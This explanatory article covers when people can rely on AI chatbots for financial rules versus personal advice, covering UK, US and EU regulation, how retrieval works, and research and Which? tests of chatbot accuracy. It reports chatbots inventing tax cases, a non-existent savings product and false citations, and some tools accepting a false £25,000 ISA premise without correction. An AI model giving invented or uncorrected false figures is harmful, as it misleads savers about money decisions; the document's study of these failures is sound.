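# When to rely on AI chatbots for financial rules and for financial advice

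## What separates looking up a financial rule from giving financial advice?

People ask AI chatbots two kinds of questions about money. Some ask what a rule is, such as a tax rate, a savings limit or the age at which they can access a pension. Others ask what they should do with their money. Financial regulators treat the two very differently, and a chatbot needs different things to answer each well. Many questions fall between the two because they involve applying a rule to someone's own figures. Most of these conversations take place with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, which are neither designed nor authorised to act as financial advisers.

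One subject can produce all of these questions. An individual savings account, or ISA, is a UK account in which savings and investments grow free of tax. A saver might ask:

1. What is the annual ISA allowance?
2. I have paid in £12,000 since April. How much more can I pay in?
3. I made a £10,000 gain on shares outside an ISA. What tax do I owe?
4. Should my spare money go into an ISA or a pension?

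Asking for the annual ISA allowance is rule lookup, which means finding and stating a published rule, rate, limit or definition that is the same for everyone who asks. The answer is £20,000 for the 2026 to 2027 tax year, and anyone can check it in a minute against the government's guide, *Individual Savings Accounts*. Answering requires knowing the current rule but nothing about the saver. A mistake usually does little harm because it is easy to catch, though a saver who trusts too high a figure may pay in too much and lose the tax exemption on the excess. The main hazard is that rules change. From April 2027, people under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, as the consumer group Which? explains, while the overall limit stays at £20,000, so an answer that gives only the overall limit will still be correct but will mislead many savers.

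The £12,000 question is an example of rule application, which means working out what a rule means for one person's facts or figures, where a correct answer exists. Subtracting £12,000 from the £20,000 allowance leaves £8,000, a sum that a saver who knows the rule can check in their head. But whoever answers has to know that the £12,000 is the total across all the saver's ISAs, since the allowance covers them together. It may also matter where the rest is going. A Lifetime ISA takes at most £4,000 a year, according to the longer government guide *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*, and after April 2027 a 40-year-old who has put £12,000 into cash will have to put the other £8,000 into something else.

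Working out capital gains tax also means applying rules, but it requires a calculation, and the question as asked leaves out most of the information needed. In the 2025 to 2026 tax year, a UK taxpayer could make £3,000 of gains free of tax. Above that, the rate on shares was 18% on the part of the gain that fitted within the unused basic-rate income band, and 24% on the rest. For someone with a salary of £45,000 and no other income or gains, the personal allowance of £12,570 reduces taxable income to £32,430, which leaves £5,270 of the £37,700 band. Of the £7,000 taxable gain, £5,270 is taxed at 18% (£948.60) and £1,730 at 24% (£415.20), for a bill of £1,363.80. On a salary of £60,000, the tax on the same gain is £1,680. An answerer who doesn't ask about the salary can get this right only by luck, and other gains and past losses matter too. The question has an exact answer, but the saver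 can check it only by redoing the calculation, and a saver who could do that would probably not have asked. A mistake means underpaid tax, with interest and possibly a penalty, or an overpayment that nobody notices.

Choosing between an ISA and a pension calls for personal advice, meaning a judgement about what a particular person should do. That judgement depends on the person's circumstances and aims and may have no single correct answer, but part of it is arithmetic. Suppose someone has £100 of earnings to save, pays income tax at rate *t* now and expects to pay it at rate *r* in retirement. An ISA takes money after tax, so 100 × (1 − *t*) goes in and comes out free of tax. A pension takes the full £100 and the saver pays tax on the way out, normally on three quarters of it, which leaves 100 × (1 − 0.75*r*). Investment growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the comparison can leave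 it out. At 20% now and 20% later, the ISA leaves £80 and the pension £85. At 40% now and 20% later, the ISA leaves £60 and the pension £85. An employer's contribution widens the gap.

The pension is usually better for tax, but it may still be the wrong choice. The saver normally cannot withdraw the money before age 55, or 57 from April 2028. Someone who wants a house deposit in three years, or who has card debt at 25% and no emergency savings, has good reasons to ignore the £85. No formula settles how much weight those reasons deserve. Ross and Lo (2026) make the same point about portfolios in *One Size Fits None*, a study of investment advice from language models. Reasonable advisers will disagree over a client's exact mix because the best mix depends on contested assumptions about returns and risk. But a recommendation that takes almost no account of the client's age, income or time horizon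 is bad advice whatever the ideal portfolio is. Ross and Lo therefore tested how far recommendations changed with the client's facts, instead of comparing them with a single correct answer.

The saver has no such test. Even the outcome decades later is weak evidence of whether the choice was sensible, because luck also affects it. A mistake can cost the saver years of growth or lock away money when they need it.

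### The UK boundary

UK law draws the line in a different place from the one just described. This line marks the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains the perimeter in a guidance manual called PERG.

The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* describes information as statements of fact or figures, whereas advice includes an element of opinion and amounts to a recommendation about what to do. Facts do not become advice merely because a customer uses them to make a decision, but selecting them can amount to advice, for instance when someone passes on only those that favour a purchase. The FCA asks what an impartial observer would think the customer could reasonably have understood. The customer's question matters a lot, and almost any response to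 an investor who asks for a recommendation is likely to be advice. Hedging makes little difference. Telling someone that an investment is a very good buy is still advice, even if the speaker adds that the decision is theirs because their finances are unknown.

Not all financial advice needs authorisation. Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, set out in *Part II Specified Activities*, covers advice to investors on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. The FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* lists the conditions that must all be met, including that the investment is a security, a structured deposit or another type on the statutory list. An ordinary savings deposit is none of these, so a tip about which bank's cash ISA to open does not meet the definition.

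The word "particular" narrows the definition even more. The FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment* places generic advice outside article 53, and its examples include general financial planning and the merits of investing in Japan rather than Europe. On that reading, "use a pension, not an ISA" is also generic, as long as nobody names a product. If the adviser then recommends the ABC Life Personal Pension, that advice falls inside the definition and the earlier generic advice becomes part of the regulated activity.

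The FCA's *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits* includes a table of typical recommendations. Telling a client to keep making the same monthly payments into a named fund counts as regulated advice. Telling the client to transfer an investment to a spouse does not, because a gift is neither a purchase nor a sale. Yet couples make such transfers to save capital gains tax, and a careless one can cost more than a month's payment into a fund. Whether advice is regulated depends on the product being discussed, even when the person's circumstances make the question difficult. Someone can therefore receive highly personal advice about the biggest financial decision of their life without anyone carrying on a regulated activity.

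The test also depends on who gives the advice. A firm authorised for some other regulated activity falls under article 53(1) only when it makes a personal recommendation. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances, and does not issue it exclusively to the public. For everyone else, the test is broader and covers advice on the merits, whether or not it is personal.

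Guidance sits between plain information and regulated advice. *Advice and guidance*, from the Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), a public body, describes it as an impartial service that helps people identify their options and narrow them down. Regulated firms, charities, employers and websites can all offer guidance, but only a regulated firm or individual can give regulated advice, according to an FCA paper on explaining the two to consumers. For the saver choosing between an ISA and a pension, guidance would explain how tax and access differ without recommending either.

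Many people want more than that but will not pay for an adviser. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimated that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million consumers. The FCA responded with targeted support, which began on 6 April 2026. A firm uses what it knows about a customer to place them in a group of people with similar characteristics or circumstances, then makes a recommendation it presents as suitable for that group. Under the definition in the FCA's *providing targeted support*, the firm must tell the customer at the same time that the recommendation is not specific to them, that it is not based on a comprehensive look at their circumstances, and which group characteristics it is based on. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* gives the example of suggesting that a customer with too much cash in an account invest through an ISA.

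A firm providing targeted support can name a particular investment, which would ordinarily count as regulated advice. Parliament therefore gave targeted support its own article, 55A, and a firm providing it is not "advising on investments" in law, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site. The firm does need permission from the FCA. Nineteen firms had that permission by December 2026, according to *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026).

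Full regulated advice carries the heaviest duty, suitability, which means the recommendation must fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and willingness to take risk. On 2 December 2026 the FCA published *PS26/27* (2026), its final rules on advice that is more limited in scope. From 2 June 2027, Wraight reports, a firm will find it easier to make a personal recommendation on one decision, such as how to invest some savings, without reviewing everything the client owns and owes. The firm must still consider whatever is relevant to that decision, and the advice must still be suitable, but the firm need not use a long questionnaire or a psychometric test to gauge the client's attitude to risk.

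### The United States and the European Union

Section 202(a)(11) of the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, directly or through publications, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Read literally, that definition would cover much of the financial press, so the Act excludes the publisher of any genuine newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of general and regular circulation.

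The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company. After he was convicted of several crimes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked the company's registration and barred him from associating with any investment adviser. It later sued to stop him from publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks. The Court sided with Lowe. Although the newsletters told readers what to buy, they counted as publications because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary and did not address any client's portfolio or needs. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a reply that a chatbot writes for one person who has just described their savings.

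Brokers, who are paid to carry out trades, follow a separate standard, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. When they recommend a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and must not put the firm's interests first. They must consider the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, tax status, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance (how much chance of loss the customer says they are willing to accept). The rule also expressly covers recommendations about which type of account to open. It therefore applies to an American broker who steers a customer towards one kind of retirement account, even before the broker names a fund, while in the UK this would still count as generic advice.

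In the EU, Article 4(1)(4) of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) defines investment advice as giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked for them. The UK inherited this wording, and the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026) still cites that article as the source of its definition. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, but not if it goes only to the public.

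Article 25(2) adds the suitability test. Before recommending anything, the firm must find out what the client knows about that type of investment, what they can afford to lose, what they are trying to achieve and how much risk they will tolerate. The detailed rules under the directive bar the firm from making a recommendation if it cannot get this information.

### One conversation, four questions

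A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that builds each answer by repeatedly computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the text so far. Its developers set billions of internal numbers by training it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant would. When it works from training alone, it has no stored copy of the tax rules to open. It produces the figure £20,000 because that figure followed similar words in many training documents. This works well for facts that are stable and widely repeated. But if a limit changed after training ended, or few pages discuss a rule, the chatbot can give a false figure in equally confident prose, an error known as a hallucination.

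Most chatbots can also use retrieval, which means the software fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the text the model uses to produce its answer. A chatbot with retrieval can reflect a rule that changed last week and link to the page so the user can check it. The search may still return an old page or another country's rule, or the answer may omit an important condition. Retrieval can also supply only published information, which is all a chatbot needs to state the ISA allowance but only part of what it needs to work out a capital gains tax bill. Choosing between an ISA and a pension depends on facts that the saver knows but nobody has published.

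Suppose a saver asks all four questions in one chat. The chatbot gives a figure for the allowance, then another when the saver mentions the £12,000. Given a salary and the gain on the shares, it works out a tax bill. Then the saver asks whether the rest should go into the ISA or the pension. This question has no single correct answer, unlike the first, which had a published one. But the reply comes just as quickly, in the same tone and layout, and nothing on the screen marks the difference. The same shift can happen after a single question, because a chatbot asked only for the allowance may add that a stocks and shares ISA tends to suit people saving for the long term.

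At an authorised firm, the same change of subject would require staff to establish whether they were giving information, targeted support or advice, and to collect the client's details before giving advice. A general-purpose chatbot has no such step built in. The FCA does not regulate it, although a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

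The earlier questions make the last answer look better supported than it is. The chat now contains a salary, a share sale and a record of ISA payments, so a reply that mentions them all will seem to be based on the saver's circumstances. But the saver gave those facts only to get answers about tax and allowances, and had no reason to bring up the card debt, the employer's matching contribution or the flat they hope to buy. An EU adviser has to ask about such things before recommending anything, while a chatbot may or may not ask.

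## How does a chatbot find a rule, and how well does it read financial regulation?

When a saver asks for the annual ISA allowance, a chatbot can answer £20,000 from its training or from a search. The two answers can look the same, but they go wrong for different reasons, and only a search can lead the saver to the page the figure came from.

### Answers from training alone

A chatbot can easily give the ISA allowance without a search because so many pages state it. A tribunal decision or a sub-paragraph of an EU directive may appear on only a few pages, and a chatbot asked for one can still make up an answer with a believable name, year and outcome.

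*Harber v HMRC* (2023) is an early British example. Felicity Harber had sold a property without telling HMRC, the UK tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax. When she appealed against the penalty, she gave the tribunal nine earlier cases in which taxpayers had supposedly won on similar grounds. HMRC's representative could not find any of them, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had invented all nine. Harber said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied the cases. The tribunal accepted that she did not know they were false, but it dismissed her appeal.

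In 2023 most chatbot answers came from training alone. A chatbot with retrieval can now search for each case by name, as HMRC did to catch the fake ones. But many chatbots search for only some questions, and searching can introduce new errors.

### What happens during a search

First, the model turns the conversation into a search query, which can leave out details. Suppose someone asks, "How much of my savings is protected if my bank goes bust?" The usual limit per person is £120,000 at each authorised firm in the UK, €100,000 at each bank in the EU and $250,000 at each bank in the US. If the query doesn't include the country, the search may return any of these limits, and the chatbot may accurately state the rule for the wrong country.

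Next, the software looks for text that matches the query, usually searching short passages instead of whole documents. Two scoring methods are common. Word matching, often with a formula called BM25, gives a higher score to passages that contain the query's words, especially rare ones. It is good at finding an exact rule number but can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. The other method uses a model to convert the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This handles rewording better than word matching does, but is worse at finding exact identifiers.

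Regulation is difficult for both methods. Provisions in different chapters of a rulebook often share almost all their wording but differ in scope or exemptions (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

The software then ranks the passages and gives the model only the top few. This step tends to drop exceptions and cross-references. For example, a firm might ask whether naming a particular fund to a customer counts as advising on investments. A search will easily find article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, which suggests that it does, but may miss article 55A, which makes an exception for targeted support. If article 55A ranks eleventh and the software sends only ten passages, the model gets no sign that anything is missing.

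The model now generates an answer from the question and the passages, but nothing forces it to stick to the passages. It can drop a condition, merge the rules for two different accounts, or give a figure from its training that contradicts the passage.

Finally, the chatbot adds citations to its answer. A cited page may exist but not support the sentence it is cited for, and readers can find this out only by opening the page. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of AI research agents by Onweller and colleagues, in which only 39% to 77% of cited claims were correct. Adding retrieval did not eliminate the problem.

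### The £12,000 limit that was cancelled

A chatbot can also cite an official page accurately and still give the wrong answer, as the planned cut to the cash ISA limit shows. The UK government announced in its Autumn Budget of 2025 that the limit for under-65s would fall to £12,000 in April 2027. HMRC's *Tax free savings newsletter 19 November 2025* (2025) listed rules to stop savers getting round the limit, including a ban on moving money from a stocks and shares ISA into a cash ISA. The government published a factsheet on those rules, *ISA reform 2027* (2026), on 23 June 2026.

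Investment firms passed on the news. Transact's *ISA reform 2027* explained that a consultation on the draft regulations would close on 2 August. IG's *ISA rule changes from April 2027* gave customers a timeline in which the £12,000 limit applied from 6 April 2027, without mentioning that it might not apply.

The new Chancellor, John Healey, then scrapped the cut in the Budget of 28 October 2026, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026) reports that HMRC has since confirmed that the limit stays at £20,000 for people under 65. The Which? explanation of the £12,000 limit is therefore out of date. A 40-year-old who puts £12,000 into cash in the 2027 to 2028 tax year will also be able to put the other £8,000 into cash.

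Suppose a 40-year-old asks in December 2026 how much they can put into a cash ISA next tax year. A model whose training data ended in mid-2025 will probably answer £20,000, which is right by luck, because its data predates the announcement of a cut to £12,000. A model with data up to summer 2026 is more likely to answer £12,000, which is wrong, because its data includes the announcement but not the later reversal.

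A chatbot with retrieval can find the reversal, but it has to pick it out from eleven months of pages about the cut. Preferring official sources does not solve the problem, since the June factsheet is official. The legislation can also mislead. According to Financial News, the government will revoke the 2026 regulations that would have cut the limit, with effect from 6 April 2027, the day the cut was due to start. Until then, a chatbot that relies on the regulations can cite genuine law for a limit that will never apply. To answer correctly, it has to check when each page was written and whether the page describes a proposal, a rule already made or a rule in force.

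The wording of the question can make this harder. "How do I get round the £12,000 cash ISA limit next April?" contains a false premise, that the limit will be £12,000, which a good answer would correct. The chatbot's search query will probably include "£12,000", which favours outdated pages. Up-to-date pages can also contain errors. *Autumn Budget announces cancellation of 2027 ISA changes* (Hempsted, 2026) sets out the new position clearly, except for one sentence that gives the limit as "£20,00".

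### Finding the right passage in a rulebook

Researchers can test the search separately if they know which passages answer each question. "RIRAG: Regulatory Information Retrieval and Answer Generation" (2024) made this possible for financial rules with a dataset called ObliQA. It contains 27,869 questions, each paired with the passages that answer it, generated from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. The paper also introduced RePASs, a score for the written answers.

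Deußer and colleagues found that ObliQA's training and test sets drew on some of the same documents, so a system could train on a passage and later face a test question about it. They divided the data again by document and dropped 989 question–passage pairs that no longer fitted. This makes their test stricter, and their results are not comparable with earlier ones.

They started with LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, and adapted it to search in three stages:

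1. They rewrote each question as a statement, hid about 80% of its words and trained the model to fill them in using the passage that answers the question. This rewards the model for connecting a claim with the text that supports it.
2. They trained it to place each question closer to its own passage than to the passages for the other questions in the same batch.
3. They combined its scores with BM25 word matching, after scaling both so that the best passage for each question scored 1. The formula was: combined score = 0.8 × embedding score + 0.2 × BM25 score.

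The third stage helps when a question includes an exact term. Suppose one passage has an embedding score of 1.0 and a BM25 score of 0.3, for a combined score of 0.86. Another has an embedding score of 0.95 but contains the exact rule number in the question, so its BM25 score is 1.0 and its combined score is 0.96. The second passage now ranks above the first.

The main measure was Recall@10, the share of correct passages that appeared in the top ten results. The collection contained 13,705 passages.

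| Search method | Correct passages in the top ten |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT, not adapted | 25.6% |
| After stage 1 | 49.5% |
| After stage 2 | 73.2% |
| After stage 3 | 77.4% |
| BM25 word matching alone | 67.8% |
| E5-large-v2, the best general-purpose model tested | 75.8% |

Legal vocabulary alone helped little with search. The full system beat the best general-purpose model by less than two percentage points, although its own model was about a third of the size. BM25, a formula that needs no training, came within ten points. Even the best method left more than a fifth of the correct passages out of the top ten results.

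That was also an easier search than a public chatbot's, because all the passages came from one jurisdiction's rulebooks, with no old news stories, foreign rules or company blogs among them. On a separate set of questions about Australian law, the same three stages put 92.3% of the correct passages in the top ten. The researchers attribute this to the type of question, which is about what a named case or legal instrument provides. The Abu Dhabi questions are about what a type of firm must do, and several provisions may be relevant. Savers' questions are usually closer to the Abu Dhabi ones, because people describe their situation and do not know the name of the rule.

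### Turning the passages into an answer

Deußer and colleagues then gave the passages to five small language models and scored the answers with RePASs. They chose small models because compliance questions are often confidential, and many firms need a system that runs on their own computers. The score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the passages support the sentences in the answer, and C measures how much the passages contradict them. O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. Other language models estimate all three.

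As a check, the researchers also ran two of the models without passages. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.657 without passages and 0.668 with them. The other showed the same gap of 0.011. Retrieval appears to matter more than these scores suggest. When the researchers read the answers written without passages, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing.

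The formula explains why such answers scored so well. Almost any rulebook will offer some support for a vague sentence about a firm's duty to keep adequate records, and the sentence makes no specific claim that a passage could contradict. For Qwen, removing the passages lowered E only from 0.894 to 0.883 and improved C from 0.189 to 0.081. O fell more, from 0.301 to 0.169, but it is only one of the three terms. The two runs used 132 and 150 questions, a difference too small to explain the result.

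Even with the passages, Qwen's answers covered only about 30% of the obligations in them. Some of those obligations may have had little to do with the question, so the figure may overstate how much the model missed. It still suggests that a model can leave out an exception even when the text it was given includes one. Further training raised Qwen's coverage to 41%. The researchers built the training examples from their own search results. They included the correct passage in 70% of the examples and left it out of the rest, so that the model would learn to use the right text and to say when the documents did not settle the question.

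This training did not help with another kind of law. On the Australian questions, the same version of Qwen scored 0.581, against 0.642 for the original model. The researchers attribute the lower score to training on short, numbered provisions, which left the model with habits that do not suit long extracts from judgments.

The model DeepSeek-R1-Distill covered 88% of the obligations without any extra training and got the highest RePASs score, 0.735. But its answers contradicted the passages more than Qwen's did and were less well supported by them. A single score can't show whether a compliance officer would prefer an exhaustive list with some errors or a short answer with gaps.

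The clearest benefit of retrieval in this study is that readers can trace an answer to a provision and check it. This is very useful in compliance work, where someone normally does check, but much less useful to a saver who never opens the link.

### European questions and corrupted answers

For many regulatory questions, no passage in the rules directly states the answer. Banks and other firms send such questions to the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which publish their replies. Rakhmasari and colleagues collected 2,138 of these questions, 1,868 from the EBA and 270 from ESMA, and graded language models' answers against the official replies.

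They first tested two freely downloadable models, Llama-3.3-70B and Apertus-70B. The prompt named the relevant law and described the background to the question but did not include the text of the law, so the models had to answer from their training. Three other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.12 to 4.57 for staying on topic and from 1.94 to 2.40 for accuracy, where 2 means several substantive errors and a partly incorrect conclusion. The answers nearly always addressed the right subject but were usually wrong in substance, so a reader who judges an answer by how relevant it sounds could be misled.

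The researchers then tried to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, to cite the law more reliably. They took 359 pairs of better and worse answers and corrupted the worse one in each pair, using errors that language models tend to make:

- **Law swap:** the answer keeps the article number but attributes it to a different law.
- **Article swap:** the answer names the same law but the wrong article.
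- **Hallucinated citation:** the answer gains a reference to a law that does not exist, such as "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039, Article 731".
- **Hallucinated text:** the answer gains an invented rule without a citation, such as an exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the better answers, while direct preference optimisation makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the corrupted one. The researchers tested the trained models on 100 new questions, using the three AI graders and a simple program that compared each answer's citations with those in the official reply.

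The program calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answer's citations that appear in the official reply) with recall (the share of the official reply's citations that appear in the answer). If the official reply cites two articles and the answer cites five, only one of which is in the official reply, precision is 1/5, or 0.2, and recall is 1/2, or 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

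The two ways of marking gave conflicting results. The AI graders gave the model trained by imitation the highest overall score, 2.28, up from 1.96 before training, but its citation F1 was the lowest, at 0.181, down from 0.245. It averaged about five citations per answer, while the models trained on preferences averaged fewer than two, and the graders seem to have scored answers higher for long lists of references. Training on preferences did not improve on the original model's citation F1 either, scoring 0.229. A version trained only on law swaps reached 0.251, but on 100 questions that gain is too small to mean much.

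The F1 score counts a model's citation as an error if the official reply doesn't include it, even when the citation is real and relevant. A low score therefore doesn't show how many citations the model invented. There is stronger evidence that the AI graders judged citations poorly. Two of them agreed on citation quality barely more than they would have by chance, with an agreement score of 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who use a second chatbot to check the first one's references may get similarly unreliable judgments.

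These scores can't be used as error rates for current chatbots, because the models in both studies are far smaller and weaker than those behind the leading general-purpose chatbots. The first two models Rakhmasari and colleagues tested also had no access to the law itself. Consumer tests are a better guide to current error rates because they put everyday money questions to the chatbots people use.

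### Checking an answer one claim at a time

One way to reduce unreliable answers is to check each claim before the user sees it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions about the reports American companies file with the SEC. The system splits an answer into single claims, sorts them into six types, such as numerical and regulatory, and looks for evidence in the filings. It then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and rewrites those that fail.

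Calculated figures need a different check, because the filing may not state the result. If an answer gives a company's gross margin as 62.4%, FinGround finds the relevant formula, takes revenue and costs from the company's tables and recalculates the margin. It accepts a difference of up to 0.5% to allow for rounding.

On one set of questions, 18.6% of the claims in answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, were contradicted or unverifiable. Giving GPT-4o FinGround's better search results reduced this to 11.3%, and the full system, which also checks claims, reduced it to 3.6%. But the full system answered about the same share of questions correctly (75.1%) as GPT-4o with the better search (75.8%). Removing unsupported claims makes an answer more faithful to its sources, but doesn't necessarily make it correct.

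The checker caught only 71.4% of false figures that were within 5% of the true value, and 4.1% of its rewrites introduced a new error. Only about 5% of the claims in the researchers' main test of error detection were regulatory, so the results are weak evidence about reading regulation.

In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) generated nine kinds of false answers, again about SEC filings, and tested how often a language model failed to detect each kind. The model missed 5.3% of the answers with false regulatory claims but 38.2% of those with reasoning errors. This is worrying for rule lookup, because applying the wrong condition from a real provision is a reasoning error and leaves no fake citation to find.

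A new prompt raised the checker's overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. However, this prompt had the checker compare each answer with the correct one as well as with the source, and the correct answer isn't available when a saver asks a real question.

Guo and colleagues also warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the source. The £12,000 cash ISA limit would pass a claim-by-claim check against the June factsheet.

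### Official answers and the law

The same caution applies to tests that treat a regulator's reply as the correct answer. EBA and ESMA replies carry weight with supervisors, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of EU law. A reply can also become outdated when the law it explains changes. A chatbot answer that matches the reply is therefore good evidence of how the regulator read the rule at the time, but weaker evidence of what the law requires now.

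A model can reach the official conclusion without reading the law correctly. One test question in *FinRegQA-EU* is whether a rule on strong customer authentication, the extra identity check on electronic payments, applies when a customer pays by invoice using a credit line. The official answer is yes. The model trained by imitation wrote 415 words with seven citations and stated the rule backwards, but still tentatively concluded that the check should apply. Another version answered "Yes" and repeated the question as a statement, without giving any reasons.

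Reference answers can also contain mistakes. The paper illustrates its corruptions with a question about converting the euro thresholds in payment rules into other currencies. The reference answer attributes those thresholds to Article 28(3) of Regulation 2022/2554, which covers the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. The thresholds are in Regulation 2018/389. The false citation may have come from the researchers' prompt, which uses it as an example of how to format a reference. The corrupted answer changes the article number to 126, but Regulation 2022/2554 has only 64 articles. A model trained on this pair would learn to prefer one false citation over another, though this one example does not show that the dataset as a whole is wrong.

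None of this matters much for the ISA allowance, because the rule is a figure that HMRC publishes. It matters more to a payments firm deciding whether it can skip an identity check. The firm needs the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because it may have to defend its decision to a supervisor or court that reads the rule differently.

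## How accurate are chatbots on everyday money questions?

The UK consumer group Which? has twice tested the AI tools people use at home by asking them common questions and having its own specialists mark the replies. Neither test measured the share of answers that were correct, although the percentages could be mistaken for that.

### Forty questions in 2025

In September 2025 Which? put 40 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers asked each one from a UK internet address in a clean browser, so earlier searches could not influence the reply. Experts, including staff from the group's money and legal helplines, marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.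 Ethical responsibility meant giving clear warnings where needed, such as a prompt to see a professional.

Perplexity scored highest at 71%, followed by AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). The AI Overviews score is the hardest to compare with the rest, because Google showed an overview for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the score for this, but the adjusted score can't measure how the tool would have done on the other 12 questions, which may have been harder.

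Each group of questions included one with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The one about money was "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" The allowance is actually £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break HMRC's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

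ChatGPT and Copilot would probably have given the right figure if asked what the allowance was. But this question was about how to invest it, which they could answer at length without checking the number. People who have misremembered a rule tend to ask questions like this, because they don't know there is anything to check.

The overall scores were a poor guide to which tools would catch the mistake. Meta AI scored lowest but corrected the figure, while Copilot scored 13 points higher and did not. Perplexity scored highest, but when researchers asked about tax codes and refunds, both Perplexity and ChatGPT linked to companies that charge high fees for claiming a refund, as well as to HMRC's free service.

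### Fifteen money questions in 2026

The 2025 scores cover law, health and travel questions as well as money. In 2026 Which? ran a second test on personal finance alone, putting 15 questions to the free versions of five tools. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviews Josh Wilson, the journalist who ran the test. Wilson chose some of the most common money searches, used a fresh browser installation for each question, and had specialists mark the answers in their own fields, such as pensions and savings.

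The markers scored each reply out of 20 on each of five criteria, partly based on a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models.

| Criterion | Gemini | Copilot | AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
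| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Overall | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy makes up only a fifth of the overall score. A reply with the wrong tax rate could get 5 out of 20 for accuracy and 17 out of 20 on each of the other four criteria, for a total of 73%, which is higher than any tool's average. Differences in overall score can also be a poor guide to differences in accuracy. Gemini scored about nine points higher than Perplexity overall, but accuracy accounted for less than two of those points, while ethical responsibility accounted for roughly half the lead.

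Even the accuracy score measures marks earned rather than the share of answers that were correct. Gemini's 67% represents about 200 out of 300 marks, with 15 questions worth 20 marks each. It could have earned that score with ten perfect answers and five worthless ones, or with 15 answers that were each about two-thirds right, which would leave a saver in a very different position.

Chatbots with similar accuracy can get very different combined scores, as a test of cryptocurrency questions shows. Greenberg reports in *Brits Turn to AI Chatbots for Financial Advice* that psyfi money, a firm that covers crypto, rated six AI tools on accuracy and several other measures, including jargon, length and price errors. The accuracy scores all fell between 8 and 8.8 out of 10, but the combined scores ran from 16 to 82 out of 100. Perplexity had the highest accuracy score but came third overall.

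In the Which? test, all five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, by ten points for Perplexity and eight for ChatGPT. Someone who has to ask about a rule can tell whether the answer is clear, but usually not whether it is accurate.

### Which questions went well and which went badly

The five tools together scored highest on questions about ways to pay off debt, how equity release works and the current state pension amount. Equity release lets older homeowners take money out of their home without moving. All five correctly described its two main types and pointed out the risks, and Gemini's answer scored 90 out of 100.

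The answers to the debt and equity release questions barely change from year to year. The state pension amount goes up every April, but an annual change evidently doesn't stop a chatbot from answering correctly. It probably helps that the government publishes one figure and many websites update it at the same time.

Banks change savings rates from week to week, and a page listing last month's best accounts looks much like a current one. When researchers asked five chatbots for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist, Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three failed to find the best rates.

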